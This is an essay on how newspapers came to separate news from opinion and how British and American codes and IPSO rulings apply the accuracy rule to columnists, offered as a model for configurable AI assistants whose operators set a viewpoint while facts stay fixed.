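# The separation of news and opinion in journalism as a model for configurable AI assistants

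## How newspapers came to separate news from opinion

Most large newspapers in Britain and the United States publish both news and opinion. The news side reports events, and readers expect it not to take sides. The opinion side argues for positions in editorials (unsigned articles giving the paper's own view), columns by regular writers, and op-eds (signed articles, usually by outside contributors). Opinion writers can be as partisan as they like, but they have to get their facts right.

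Some companies that develop AI assistants now similarly promise that customers can set an assistant's tone or viewpoint without changing the facts. Knowing what the newspapers' rule requires helps in judging whether it is a good model for these assistants, but the rule is hard to state precisely. Newspapers developed it gradually, from parts that serve different purposes.

### The party press

Newspapers mixed news and opinion in the 18th and 19th centuries and separated them only in the 20th, according to Nieman Lab's *Journalists know news and opinion are separate* (2020). Most 19th-century American papers were openly affiliated with a political party. Politicians funded new papers and bailed them out when they ran short of money, and officeholders steered printing contracts to editors who supported them. The share of American political newspapers claiming to be independent of a party rose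 from 11 percent in 1870 to 62 percent in 1920.

Scholars disagree about when newspapers broke from political parties. According to *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of US Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, one historian finds independent journalism well established by the mid-1880s, another dates the break to 1896, and a group of economists points to the whole period from 1870 to 1920. Part of the disagreement is probably about what independence means, since a paper could stop calling itself Republican well before its reporting stopped favoring the party.

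American newspapers had only partly separated news from opinion by 1913, when the British newspaper manager George Dibblee described them in *The Newspaper*. He reported that editors struck every word of personal opinion out of ordinary news, so a reporter could not call a meeting successful or a statesman eloquent. But in political coverage, he wrote, the party papers gave their readers both news and comment with "highly-coloured bias". So banning opinionated words had not removed slant, meaning the choice, ordering and wording of material to favour one side.

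### Scott's sentence and Dibblee's objection

The best-known statement of the rule that newspapers should separate news from opinion comes from C. P. Scott, who had edited the Manchester Guardian for almost fifty years and by 1921 also owned it. His essay *A Hundred Years* (Scott, 1921) marked the paper's centenary and is mostly about what sort of institution a newspaper is. Scott argued that a newspaper has to support itself like any business, but that it also influences people's minds and consciences. Because a newspaper is bound to be something of a monopoly, he thought its first duty was to resist the temptations of monopoly. He saw its main job as gathering news, and said it must keep the supply untainted.

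Scott then wrote, in a sentence that people rarely quote, that truth must not suffer in what the paper gives, "nor in what it does not give, nor in the mode of presentation". His famous line, "Comment is free, but facts are sacred", comes after it.

Suppose a city council votes one evening to shorten library hours and to open two clinics. A paper that dislikes the council runs the library story on its front page, with the word "slashed" in the headline, and leaves the clinics out. Every statement in the story is true, so someone who knows only the slogan could say that the paper has respected the facts. But the paper has broken the rule in Scott's longer sentence twice, by omitting the clinics and by the way it presented the library story.

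He set a looser standard for comment than for news. He thought opponents had as much right to be heard as friends, and that a writer should be frank but fairness mattered more. He called this restraint "self-imposed" and the whole approach an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches.

Eight years earlier Dibblee had explained why it is so hard to reach. He knew Scott's office well, having been the Guardian's business manager while Scott edited it. He became a trustee of the paper in 1905, when its proprietor died. The proprietor had recommended selling to Scott for £10,000, but according to Monck's *Facts and opinion*, the trustees raised the price to £242,000 and Dibblee left when Scott bought the paper. The two men had some reason to be on poor terms, but Dibblee's argument doesn't depend on that.

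Dibblee argued that the habits that make up a paper's policy and produce its editorials also shape its news, mostly without anyone noticing. They influence which events get written up, which of the resulting items get into the paper, and how each item is worded and divided into paragraphs. By Dibblee's account, almost every issue leaves out at least as much news copy as it prints. Readers who distrust a paper's politics are on their guard when they read its editorials, but they relax when they turn to the news and accept as plain fact statements that may have gone through "three unconscious garblings". Dibblee drew the odd conclusion that a newspaper persuades readers more through its news, where it isn't trying to, than through its editorials.

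His own example was London, where nearly all the important dailies had ended up on one side of politics after the Boer War. He thought they distorted the truth in good faith, and he made a point of praising their honesty.

The steps Dibblee describes as ordinary working habit closely match the ways of wronging the truth that Scott forbids. They disagree over whether an editor can obey a rule against something he doesn't know he is doing. A reader replying to Monck made the usual defence that choosing stories is a professional judgement, which a good editor makes within a framework of values he can explain. That seems right about deliberate choices, but it is a weaker defence of the unconscious ones that worried Dibblee.

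### The American code and the op-ed page

American editors were meanwhile trying to write the rule down. In *The Problems of Journalism*, Rodgers (2007) examined the trade weekly *Editor & Publisher* from 1901 to 1923 and found more than 500 items on the ethics of the press. Some proposals were drastic, such as a California publisher's 1907 call for a commission to license journalists and "keep liars out of the newspaper calling". The New York World took a more practical step in 1913 by setting up a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play, which investigated complaints and set penalties for careless or faked reporting. According to an article that November, the bureau corrected misstatements in the paper's editorial columns as well as its news columns, so at least one large newspaper was by then holding its opinion writers to account for their facts.

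Others, such as the journalist Walter Lippmann, worried more about the news. In *Liberty and the News*, he called the news columns "common carriers", a term for businesses such as railways that have to take everybody's goods. He thought democracy could not work if the people who control the news decided by their own consciences what to report and for what purpose.

The American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted journalism's first nationwide code, the Canons of Journalism, in 1922 or 1923. Rodgers gives 1923, while the society's own page, American Society of Newspaper Editors' *Canons of Journalism* (1922), gives 1922. The society revised and renamed the code in 1975, according to the same page. In a school district's lightly reworded copy, Yarmouth Schools' *Student Publications*, news reports should be free of opinion and bias of any kind. Articles "unmistakably devoted to advocacy",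 or signed by a writer giving his own conclusions, are exempt.

In the Canons, the editors condemned all partisanship in news columns as an attack on a basic principle of the profession, but in editorials they condemned only partisanship that "knowingly departs from the truth". An editorial writer could therefore take a side, as long as he didn't lie for it. The word "knowingly" left out careless errors, but a separate clause partly covered them by saying that a newspaper has no excuse for inaccuracy within its control. The Canons also made it a duty to publish corrections. The editors admitted that they had no authority to enforce any of these rules.

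These editors were thinking mostly of a paper's own opinions, while the modern op-ed page brought in outside writers. The Chicago Tribune tried a separate opinion page in 1912, and in the 1920s the New York World ran its own columnists opposite the editorials (hence the name). But the version that other papers copied began at the New York Times on 21 September 1970.

Socolow (2010), in *A Profitable Public Sphere*, traces the New York Times's op-ed page to a piece of public relations. In 1956 John Oakes, a member of the paper's editorial board, received an article that argued the Suez Canal Company's case against Egypt's seizure of the canal. A friend of his who worked for the company had drafted it. Oakes liked it, but the Times had nowhere to put a short essay by an outsider, so the friend took it to the rival Herald Tribune, which printed it under the name of the company's chairman. Oakes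 then spent years arguing for a page for such pieces. He believed that a newspaper should make its readers think, and that it could not do so by printing only views it agreed with. When the Times announced the page, its publisher said that articles disagreeing with the paper's editorial position would be particularly welcome.

Much of the delay came from a dispute between the news and editorial departments, which each wanted control of the page. The publisher could not settle it and shelved the plan in 1967. He revived it in 1969, when he was about to raise the paper's price and wanted to keep readers. Oakes got authority over the page, and an editor from the news department ran it day to day. A quarter of the space went to a premium advertisement, often written to look like the essays beside it. Oakes hated this arrangement. He said later that he was happy to publish oil company presidents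 and had done so many times. But he objected to a company paying to avoid the editing that every other contributor went through.

### Three rules under one name

Journalists can mean any of three rules by "the separation of news and opinion," and treating the three as one causes much confusion.

One rule keeps the staffs separate. Kevin Lerner, the journalism professor who wrote the Nieman Lab article, calls it a tenet of American journalism that reporters on the news side stay entirely independent of the opinion side. The quarrel at the Times was over this rule. Another rule is that opinion should carry a visible mark, such as a signature, a heading or a page of its own, so that readers know what they are reading. The exemption in the Canons depends on this labeling. A third rule is that opinion writers, who do not have to be impartial, must still get their facts right, as news reporters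 must.

A paper can keep one of these rules and break another. A newsletter with a single author can't have separate staffs, but it can label its opinions and get its facts right. The Wall Street Journal has separate staffs, but in July 2020 more than 280 members of its news team complained in a letter to the publisher that the opinion desk lacked fact-checking and seemed to disregard evidence. The editorial board attributed the letter to "progressive cancel culture". The Objective's *A bad op-ed is more than just a bad take*, which recounts the episode, argues that newspapers too often use the separation of staffs to deflect criticism of false claims on their opinion pages. If that is so, separating the staffs can make opinion pages less accurate, because the news staff who know the facts have no say over what those pages publish.

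The three rules still let an owner choose the slant of the opinion section, and owners do, sometimes in public. On 26 February 2025 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and owner of the Washington Post, told the paper's staff that its opinion pages would carry pieces every day in defence of personal liberties and free markets. The pages would cover other topics too, but "viewpoints opposing those pillars will be left to be published by others", according to his note, quoted in TheWrap's *Washington Post Opinion Editor Quits as Jeff Bezos Sets New Focus*. The opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned rather than lead the change.

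To explain his decision, Bezos wrote, in a passage that The New Republic quotes, that a newspaper with a local monopoly might once have seen it as a service to bring its readers every view, but that "the internet does that job" now. Scott also started from monopoly, but he thought that opponents had a right to be heard. Bezos's position is roughly that a newspaper no longer has this duty once it loses its monopoly. Marty Baron, a former editor of the Post, did not accept this as the real motive. Kellman (2025), in *Washington Post owner Jeff Bezos says opinion pages will defend free market*, quotes him saying that Bezos acted out of fear for his other businesses.

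Whatever the motive, the Post's instruction is compatible with the accuracy rule. Under the instruction, writers must argue one side, but a column defending free markets can be as accurate as any other. The instruction conflicts with Scott's wish that opponents get a hearing and with the Times's 1970 invitation to dissenters, so criticism of the Post has to rest on one of those standards.

### From newspapers to assistants

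A configurable assistant is an AI assistant that lets someone other than its developer set its tone, emphasis or viewpoint. Often this is an operator, a business or person who builds a product on a developer's AI model and gives it instructions that apply to every conversation. (OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls operators "developers".) The user, the person typing the questions, can often adjust the assistant as well.

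Suppose a trade union and an employers' federation each put an assistant on their website, both running on the same model. The union instructs its assistant to argue for a higher minimum wage, and the federation instructs its own to argue against one. A visitor asks each assistant what happened after the last increase. The answers can differ in tone and in the conclusion they argue for, but if both assistants give a figure for how many workers got a raise, the figures should match. In this report, "fixed facts" means the requirement that an assistant's factual statements stay the same whatever slant someone has set.

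The operator is in roughly Bezos's position, free to pick a side but not supposed to change the facts. The comparison with a newspaper rests mainly on this accuracy rule. The staff rule has no obvious counterpart, since the same model writes for the union and the federation and also answers neutral questions for everyone else. Labels could carry over, but only if someone adds them, and a visitor to a website may not know that its owner has given the assistant a side.

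Keeping the facts fixed is also closer to Scott's slogan than to his full sentence, because the union's assistant could get every number right and still never mention the job losses that the federation's assistant puts first.

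## What the accuracy rule asks of opinion writers

In Britain, the accuracy rule is Clause 1 of the Editors' Code of Practice. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee, made up of editors and lay members, writes the code. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a regulator that publishers join voluntarily, enforces it through contracts with its members. The current version took effect on 1 January 2025 and appears in the committee's *The Code in full*. Its preamble protects the freedom "to be partisan" and makes editors responsible for ensuring that outside contributors, including those who aren't journalists, follow the code. An op-ed by a retired nurse falls under the same clause as a front-page report by the political editor. The clause also covers anything a paper produces with the help of artificial intelligence, according to *The Editors' Codebook* (2026), the committee's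 handbook to the code and IPSO's rulings.

### The parts of Clause 1

Four parts of the clause bear on opinion writing (a fifth covers a paper's reports of its own libel cases):

1. Papers must take care not to publish anything inaccurate, misleading or distorted. This includes headlines that go beyond what the article supports.
2. If a significant inaccuracy gets through, the paper must correct it promptly and with "due prominence", and apologise where appropriate.
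3. Papers must give a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies, when someone reasonably calls for it.
4. Papers are free to "editorialise and campaign", but must clearly distinguish comment, conjecture and fact.

A paper can defend some breaches of the code, such as intruding on someone's privacy, by showing that it acted in the public interest, but it can't defend inaccuracy that way.

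The duty of care covers what people at the paper did before publication. In *Adjudication*, a 2018 ruling on a complaint against the Financial Times, Callus called it a rule against "slapdash journalism", which a paper breaks only by printing an error that a careful newsroom could and should have avoided. Callus was the Financial Times's own complaints commissioner, and the newspaper includes Clause 1 in its code. The duty to correct applies after publication, and a paper breaks it by refusing to correct a significant error, even one it made innocently.

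So a paper can print a false sentence without being careless, and break the clause later by leaving it uncorrected. Mail Online did this with a story claiming that Dyson's move to Asia meant the technology company would no longer be British-registered. The claim came from a respected news agency, and many other publications had printed it word for word, unchallenged. IPSO decided that Mail Online had reasonably relied on it and taken enough care. But the claim was wrong, and Mail Online had not offered to correct it, so IPSO found a breach of the duty to correct.

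The fixed-facts requirement for AI assistants applies only to what the assistants state and has no equivalent of the duty of care. If the union's assistant and the federation's give different figures, the requirement has not been met, however carefully the developer tested the model.

The duty to correct covers only significant errors, which IPSO judges by their effect on the reader. The Daily Express ran a picture of a child reaching for a handgun alongside a story about children who held shotgun certificates. IPSO found this significant because readers could conclude that police were licensing handguns to children. When the paper's website used a picture of illegal machine guns for a story about the risk of gun massacres, IPSO did not require a correction, because the picture showed readers only that the story was about guns.

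A correction can have "due prominence" without being as prominent as the original article. A paper can usually put corrections in a regular column, as long as readers know where to find it. IPSO rejected a correction that the Sunday Express had printed on its letters page, page 30, because the page wasn't marked as a place for corrections. It also made The Times put a notice on its front page after the paper had used page 24 to correct an election story about Labour's tax plans. Novara Media, a left-wing British news site, sets a higher standard in its *Editorial Standards Code*, under which corrections should normally have equal prominence.

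Papers can sometimes meet their obligations under the accuracy rule by printing a reply. The Times ran an inaccurate editorial about immigration figures, then published a letter about the error from the campaign group Migration Watch. The fact-checking charity Full Fact complained that a letter was not enough and that the paper should have issued a correction. IPSO sided with The Times, which had also attached the letter to the online version of the editorial. Readers of the letter therefore got the correct information from a campaign group rather than from the paper itself.

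The duty to distinguish comment from fact both protects and restrains opinion writers. According to the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, it may require a columnist to justify the factual basis of an argument. IPSO has had to decide case by case which sentences in a column are statements of fact.

Clause 1 covers more than Scott's slogan but less than his full sentence about what a paper gives, what it leaves out and how it presents things. Its ban on misleading and distorted material covers presentation, but the clause mostly does not cover omission. In the High Court judgment *Coulter v Independent Press Standards Organisation CIC (IPSO)*, Warby (2018) recounts a complaint that a Times report of a public meeting had ignored the invited speakers. IPSO replied that the paper did not have to give a balanced account of what people said there. If a news report may leave out the invited speakers,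 a columnist can presumably leave out the other side's best evidence.

### From submission to publication

Clause 1 does not tell editors how to check an opinion piece. For that, the most detailed account is the New York Times' *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*, the paper's policy for outside contributors. ("Guest essay" is its current name for an op-ed.)

Suppose a doctor wants to argue in the Times that her state should extend public health insurance. When she submits her essay, she explains her connection to the subject and includes sources for her key claims. If the Times accepts the essay, she has to send an annotated copy that lists a source for every factual assertion.

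The Times then checks facts that anyone can look up, such as the number of Americans without insurance. It also examines broader claims, such as its example of a statement that Laos is among the most corrupt countries in the world, which a writer might have to qualify or make more precise. So if the doctor has written that no state ever regretted such a policy, she should expect to cut or soften the sentence. The Times also checks whether the studies she cites used sound methods and whether she has presented their data with "precision and balance", and it prefers the original research to a news article about it.

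The doctor may also have to contact the people she criticises. Kathleen Kingsbury, who runs the opinion section, told Columbia Journalism Review (*Almost Persuaded*, 2026) that columnists and outside writers are asked to give those they criticise a chance to respond. The responses don't always appear in the published piece.

If an opinion writer and the Times disagree about a fact, the paper decides, because it does not publish facts it cannot verify. Yet under its policy the writer bears "ultimate responsibility" for accuracy. Any correction stays permanently on the record, and editors consider past errors when they decide whether to take more of her work. British papers can't shift responsibility in this way. When three of them printed a news agency's false claim about what a court had heard, IPSO held each paper responsible.

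Smaller papers ask for less. The Bangor Daily News, a regional paper in Maine, asks readers who send in op-eds and letters to cite sources and include links. Its editors refuse pieces that treat an accusation of crime as proof of guilt, or that speculate wildly about why someone made a decision. But they don't claim to be the "ultimate arbiters of fact". When people interpret the evidence differently, the editors prefer to let writers speak.

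The New York Times used to give its staff columnists much more freedom than outside writers. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Op-Eds And Fact-Checking* (2008), the paper had long exempted its op-ed columnists from the editing and fact-checking that news stories received. The article appeared after the columnist Bill Kristol repeated a conservative website's false claim that Barack Obama had attended a particular sermon by his pastor.

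Kingsbury took over the section in 2020, after her predecessor resigned over an op-ed that he had not read before it ran. She added layers of editorial review and more fact-checkers. Matthew Rose, the section's editorial director, told Columbia Journalism Review that he "would not draw any difference" between its standards and the newsroom's. Rose was describing his own department, and his comment doesn't show whether the checking works. But one outside contributor, Ankush Khardori, said the checking was more rigorous than at any other outlet he had written for.

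Even when opinion writers and reporters are held to the same standard of accuracy, opinion writers can assert things that reporters have to attribute. In June 2026 the columnist Lydia Polgreen reported from Lebanon that the country's army was weak partly because American policy aimed to keep armies in the region weaker than Israel's. Columbia Journalism Review points out that a reporter writing a news story would probably have credited this claim to an expert and followed it with a response from the State Department. Polgreen could state it in her own voice. Her readers therefore get less help in telling whether anyone disputes the claim, even if it is true.

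### Can checking suppress a view?

An editor who dislikes an argument can reject it openly, but she can also keep asking for sources until the writer gives up. Looper reports in *Belief and facts* that activists complained of roughly this when they accused the opinion editor of Lookout Local, a news outlet in Santa Cruz, California, of fact-checking their op-eds too heavily. The editor asked other opinion editors for advice.

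Jim Boren, a longtime newspaper editor who now directs an institute on media and public trust, replied that writers are entitled to any opinion, but their factual statements must be accurate and go through the standard checks. Looper follows the same rule for opinion pieces at her newspaper, though she allows columns slightly more leeway because they carry a large "opinion" label.

This is a good answer to a writer who wants to print something false, but a weaker one to a writer who suspects that editors check some views harder than others. Boren's rule protects the second writer only if the checks are standard, meaning that editors demand as much evidence from people they agree with as from people they don't. To show that checking had suppressed a view, critics would have to compare how editors treated both sides, since one writer's bad experience would not be enough evidence.

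Paul Krugman, the economist who left the New York Times in December 2024 after nearly 25 years as a columnist, objected instead to how heavily he was edited. *Columnist Krugman on why he left NY Times* (Roush, 2025) quotes him saying that his editors had always touched his columns very lightly, until the editing became "extremely intrusive" and he felt pressure over his choice of subject. In a later post, quoted in Fox News' *Ex-NY Times columnist claims paper, media 'sane-washing' Donald Trump*, he described going from one level of editing to three. He wrote that the rewrites nearly always involved "toning down, introducing unnecessary qualifiers, and, as I saw it, false equivalence", and that he would then rewrite them to restore his argument. In *If Paul Krugman Didn't Have Enough Juice at the New York Times*, the freelance writer Freddie deBoer similarly called the editing of his last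 piece for the paper "bizarrely onerous" and thought its main aim was to remove his style.

In these passages both men object to changes in tone and emphasis, which the accuracy rule is supposed to leave to the writer. Neither complains that a fact-checker wrongly called a statement false. But in practice, fact-checking is hard to separate from editing tone and emphasis. An editor who asks a writer to qualify a sweeping claim, as the Times policy allows, is both checking a fact and softening an argument. Krugman may have been right about his own columns, but that would not weaken the case for fact-checking.

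I find a different version of the objection more troubling.

Fact-checking favours writers who have documents. The Bangor Daily News finds it especially hard to print first-hand accusations, such as a dispute with a neighbour or a bad experience at a local business, when the writer has no evidence. The paper says such disputes often belong in the news section, with another institution's complaints department or in court, where every side gets a hearing. That is reasonable, but some of these writers will be telling the truth, and their claims can still fail the check because nobody wrote anything down at the time.

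### From complaint to correction

After publication, the accuracy rule depends largely on readers who complain. Shah explains in *A question of accuracy*, on IPSO's website, that anyone can complain to the regulator about an article they think is inaccurate.

In June 2020, a reader called Craig Nulty complained about a Daily Express column by the thriller writer Frederick Forsyth on Britain's trade talks with the European Union. Forsyth wrote that Britain looked likely to end up trading under World Trade Organisation rules, "and so what?" He added that Canada and Australia traded with the EU and prospered, and concluded that "that will do us nicely". Nulty said this gave the false impression that both countries traded with the EU under those rules.

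The paper denied any breach. It argued Forsyth had meant that an arrangement like Canada's, one like Australia's or World Trade Organisation rules would each suit Britain. It offered to reword his last sentence online and add a footnote explaining that the two countries traded under different, agreed rules, but it did not offer to print anything.

IPSO's reasoning in *09479-20 Nulty v Daily Express* (2020) depended on the order of the sentences. Forsyth mentioned the World Trade Organisation rules, then Canada and Australia, and then remarked that "that" would do nicely, so readers would take "that" to mean those rules. IPSO found the passage misleading, although Canada and Australia do trade with the EU and Forsyth had not said outright that they did so under World Trade Organisation rules. It also found that the paper had not taken care over the passage and that the error was significant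 in a column about a trade deal. The footnote was not a sufficient correction because it did not adequately identify the original mistake and would not have reached print readers.

IPSO ordered a correction online and in the paper's regular corrections column. The correction had to state that IPSO had upheld a complaint, and the paper had to agree its wording and position with IPSO in advance. IPSO chose a correction over a heavier penalty because the claim was not the central point of Forsyth's column. The column appeared on 5 June, and Nulty complained on 15 June. IPSO finished with the case on 11 September and published its ruling on 8 October, four months after the column appeared.

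An opinion writer has some room to summarise an opponent's position, but almost none to alter a quotation. The Financial Times handles complaints itself, and in the case that Callus decided, a columnist had written about Accrol, a company that makes toilet rolls and tissues. She reported its chairman as saying that the pressure on prices showed no sign of abating. He had actually said this about the oversupply of paper, which he said was keeping prices competitive. The journalist and then the editor rejected his complaint, so he appealed to the commissioner. Callus dismissed the appeal because oversupply and low prices amounted to the same thing in that market and the columnist had paraphrased fairly. If she had put those words in quotation marks, Callus would have found a breach even if the meaning had been the same.

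### What the codes can compel

IPSO can order a member to publish a correction or the full text of a ruling, and can decide where it appears. It can also fine a publisher up to £1 million, but only after an investigation into serious and systemic breaches. It cannot order an apology or make a paper take an article down, according to the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, but it can find a paper in breach for failing to apologise. Two Scottish papers printed the same false story about a dentist's libel case, and both corrected it. IPSO found that The Courier, which also apologised, had met its duty to correct, but ruled against The Herald, which did not apologise.

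These powers come from contracts, so they apply only to publishers that have signed. Other publishers can adopt the code's wording without submitting to the regulator. The Guardian's *Editorial Code of Practice Guidelines* (2026) repeats the first four parts of Clause 1 almost word for word, but omits the sentence that lets IPSO decide how prominent a correction should be. The American policies, from the New York Times and the Bangor Daily News, are also internal rules, and neither names an outside body to which a reader could appeal.

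Even a complainant who reaches IPSO has few options if he thinks it has decided wrongly, as Jonathan Coulter found. He and 29 others complained about The Times's coverage of a meeting at the House of Lords in October 2016, and he also complained about a Sunday Times column on the same event. IPSO upheld one point, that a news report had wrongly said the audience applauded a remark about Hitler, and The Times printed a correction the following June. But IPSO rejected the complaints about two opinion columns, and it declined to rule on how the articles had portrayed Baroness Tonge, who chaired the meeting, because she had not complained herself.

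Coulter first went to IPSO's independent reviewer, who can consider only whether the process was substantially flawed. He then asked the High Court to quash the decisions. The judge, Warby, explained that a court conducting this kind of review asks only whether the body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was right. He agreed with Coulter that a factual claim is still factual when it appears in an opinion piece, and thought it would be irrational to treat it otherwise. But he found that IPSO had not done so, and had read the disputed passages in context, as it was entitled to do.

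The judge also confirmed that the duty of care is "not an absolute duty of accuracy", so a paper can meet it and still publish something partly wrong. He noted that IPSO has no power to obtain evidence or to make outsiders take part in its process. If the only person who knows what happened stays silent, IPSO may be unable to establish the facts.

He dismissed the claim in April 2018 without deciding whether the courts can review IPSO's decisions. Both sides had accepted that they can, but he doubted that the answer was so simple, since IPSO is a private body with no basis in statute. He recommended that if the question came up again unopposed, the court should consider appointing a lawyer so that it heard both sides.

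## Where fact ends and opinion begins

The accuracy rule covers a columnist's facts but not her opinions, so an editor has to decide which are which before applying it. A developer who promises that facts will stay the same across assistants faces the same decision. Suppose the employers' federation's assistant tells a visitor that the last rise in the minimum wage "destroyed jobs". The union's assistant should agree if that is a statement of fact, but it can say the opposite if the claim is part of the viewpoint the federation chose.

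Most sentences in opinion columns are a bit of both.

### Six sentences about buses

Suppose a columnist on a city newspaper sends her editor this paragraph:

> The council spent £6 million on its bus scheme last year. The new bus lanes have killed ten of the fifty shops on the high street. Within three years the scheme's running costs will close two libraries. Councillor Hale pushed it through to please the bus company that paid for her campaign. The scheme is the work of anti-car extremists. The money should have gone on mending the roads.

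The £6 million is a checkable fact, meaning that people can confirm or refute it with evidence they would all accept, whatever they think of buses. The editor finds the figure in the council's accounts. He also finds that £4.5 million of it was a national grant, which the council could spend only on buses. Some editors would insist on mentioning the grant, while others would leave the sentence alone because it is true and Clause 1 mostly does not cover omission.

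The columnist's claim that the bus lanes killed the shops is a claim about cause. Ten shops did close, but to know whether the lanes were responsible, she needs some idea of what would have happened without them. Suppose a similar street across the river, with no bus lanes, went from 60 shops to 51 in the same year, a loss of 15 percent. At that rate the high street would have lost seven or eight of its shops anyway, and the lanes might explain only two or three closures. One comparison can't settle the matter, since the streets may differ in other ways, but it makes "killed" look careless.

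The editor could change the sentence to "Ten of the fifty shops on the high street have closed since the bus lanes opened." This is true, but most readers will still blame the lanes. Some competent editors would think the change had fixed the problem, while others would think it had made the problem worse, because the columnist now gives the same impression without saying anything a fact-checker could object to.

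The columnist's claim that the libraries will close is a prediction, so it can't be true or false yet, but her grounds for it can be checked now. If the scheme costs £500,000 a year to run, and two libraries cost about the same, she has some basis for her guess. If the scheme costs £50,000, the editor should not let the sentence run, because it gives readers a false idea of the council's finances today. Editors would also disagree about the word "will". Changing it to "could", the sort of qualifier that Krugman resented, makes the sentence more accurate but weaker.

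The sentence about Councillor Hale contains an inference about her motive. The editor can't check what she was thinking, but he can check the donation. If the company gave £2,000 towards a £10,000 campaign, "paid for her campaign" has to become "gave money to her campaign". The motive is still the columnist's guess. Some editors would print it on the grounds that readers know a columnist can't be sure what a councillor was thinking. Others would want the columnist to write "I suspect", or to ring Hale first, because the sentence comes close to accusing her of corruption.

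The word "extremists" both describes people and condemns them. A columnist who calls councillors extremists has much stronger evidence if they want to ban private cars from the whole city than if they voted for bus lanes on four streets. But her editor cannot measure where extremism begins.

Some words that sound like judgements, such as "unpopular", also imply a factual claim about how many people hold a view. In 2022 a BBC radio presenter said that the author J. K. Rowling had a "very unpopular opinion" about gender identity. According to Press Gazette's *Media mistakes and rulings* (2022), the BBC's complaints unit called this potentially misleading because there was no conclusive evidence that most people objected to her views. If the columnist had called the bus scheme unpopular, her editor could have asked for a poll to support the claim.

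The last sentence is a value judgement, a statement about what is good, bad or worth doing. Nobody can prove that roads matter more than buses. But the columnist assumes that the council could have spent the money on roads, and because of the grant it could have spent only £1.5 million that way. One editor would make her use the smaller figure, while another might accept that she is complaining about the national government's conditions, which would make £6 million the right figure but require another sentence to explain why.

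Five of the six sentences express some kind of opinion, and all five depend on facts the editor can look up. He therefore can't apply the accuracy rule by marking each sentence "fact" or "opinion".

### Where IPSO has drawn the line

IPSO leaves columnists free to express opinions, but it treats a checkable fact much the same way in a column as in a news report. In a November 2022 opinion article for the Jewish Chronicle, the academic Zoe Strimpel wrote that Iran had repeatedly vowed to wipe Jews off the face of the Earth. Maher reports in *Jewish Chronicle rapped over claim* that IPSO ordered a correction because Iran's leaders had instead called for the destruction of Israel.

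In another case at the same paper, IPSO had to separate fact from opinion within a single anecdote. Stephen Pollard, a former editor of the Jewish Chronicle, wrote in July 2021 about Tom Gauterin, who had criticised him on Twitter. Pollard had complained to Gauterin's employer about tweets he considered antisemitic. Gauterin then left his job, and Pollard concluded that he had "suffered the consequences of his bigotry". Gauterin denied being an antisemite. He agreed that he had lost his job in connection with his tweets, but said he had not known of any allegation that they were antisemitic.

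IPSO accepted "antisemitic" as Pollard's opinion because he had clearly presented it as one, according to the journalism trade publication Press Gazette (2022). But IPSO found that he had misleadingly presented his guess about why the employer had acted as fact. The paper had to put a correction below the article. Pollard could presumably have avoided the breach by writing "I assume".

Jeremy Clarkson made a much wilder guess without breaching the accuracy clause. In a column for the Sun about how much he hated Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex, he wrote that she had "obviously used some vivid bedroom promises" to turn Prince Harry into a "warrior of woke". Tobitt reports in *IPSO says Jeremy Clarkson's Meghan Markle Sun column was sexist* that more than 25,100 people complained, a record for IPSO. IPSO decided that the column was clearly comment, so Clarkson was free to use conjecture. It ruled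 against the Sun under the code's discrimination clause instead, because of how he had written about the duchess as a woman.

The difference between the Pollard and Clarkson cases probably lies in what a reader would think each writer knew. It can't be how likely each guess was to be true, because Pollard's was far more plausible. Pollard had taken part in the events he described and might well have heard from the employer. Few readers would suppose that Clarkson had a source for the bedroom promises. If this explanation is right, a columnist is sometimes safer making a ridiculous guess than a sensible one, because readers are less likely to think it came from a source.

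The duty to distinguish comment, conjecture and fact also applies to news. In 2019 the websites of the Mirror and the Express ran articles about women who had fled Britain to escape abusive former partners. Both featured the same unnamed woman, who had gone to Cyprus with her children. A man complained that he was the former partner and had not abused her. The publishers said they had gathered police reports, court orders and other documents, but refused to give these to IPSO to protect the woman and her children.

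IPSO ruled against both websites because, as Press Gazette reports, they had stated the abuse as fact and could not demonstrate that it was true. It made no finding on whether the abuse had happened. The reporters could have attributed the allegation to the woman instead. In these rulings, at least, whether a paper could state something as fact depended on the evidence it was willing to show, so even a true statement could have failed.

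### "Fake news" and Ward's objection

The most disputed of these rulings concerns a Times column by Viscount Ridley, published on 6 February 2017. It discussed John Bates, a climate scientist formerly at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Bates had complained in a blog about how former colleagues had archived the temperature data behind a 2015 study suggesting that global warming had not paused in the 2000s. Ridley wrote that scientists themselves had been indulging in "alternative facts, fake news and policy-based evidence".

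Bob Ward, who works on climate policy at the London School of Economics, complained to IPSO. He disputed what Bates had said and argued that Ridley had misrepresented its significance. The Times replied that Bates had checked the article's accuracy before it ran.

Ponsford (2017) reports in *Regulator IPSO says Times columnist's 'fake news' jibe against climate change scientists* that IPSO thought Ridley's description of the claims very strong. IPSO also noted that it seemed to conflict with Bates's later public statement that there had been "no data tampering, no data changing, nothing malicious". But in his blog Bates had accused colleagues of putting a "thumb on the scale" and of flagrantly manipulating guidelines on scientific integrity. IPSO concluded on balance that Ridley was entitled to use "fake news" and "alternative facts" to describe Bates's allegations, because they were "ill-defined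 terms".

Ward replied in an article on the LSE website that the column contained at least 11 false claims and that IPSO had allowed them all by treating the column as wholly opinion. In his view, IPSO checks only whether a writer has represented opinions accurately and ignores whether those opinions are based on facts. He quoted an earlier ruling on a Spectator article about ocean acidification, in which IPSO said that its role was not "to resolve conflicting evidence in relation to matters under debate".

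Ward overstates this a little. IPSO did separate the claims in Ridley's column from his opinions, and it checked that he had reported Bates's claims accurately and presented them as claims. But Ward's objection is strongest here, because a columnist who accurately reports someone else's mistaken claim breaks no rule, even though the mistake reaches readers and he can base any opinion he likes on it.

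IPSO's reluctance to judge the science is understandable, since it can't compel anyone to give evidence. This reluctance also lets a columnist rely on one respectable study when others disagree. IPSO allowed The Spectator to say that cold kills many more people than heat, based on research in The Lancet that linked about 8.5 percent of deaths worldwide to cold and 0.9 percent to heat. Press Gazette reports that IPSO accepted this although other papers might reach different conclusions. That seems fair to the writer, but if IPSO won't settle "matters under debate", a columnist can make a well-established finding look like one just by disputing it.

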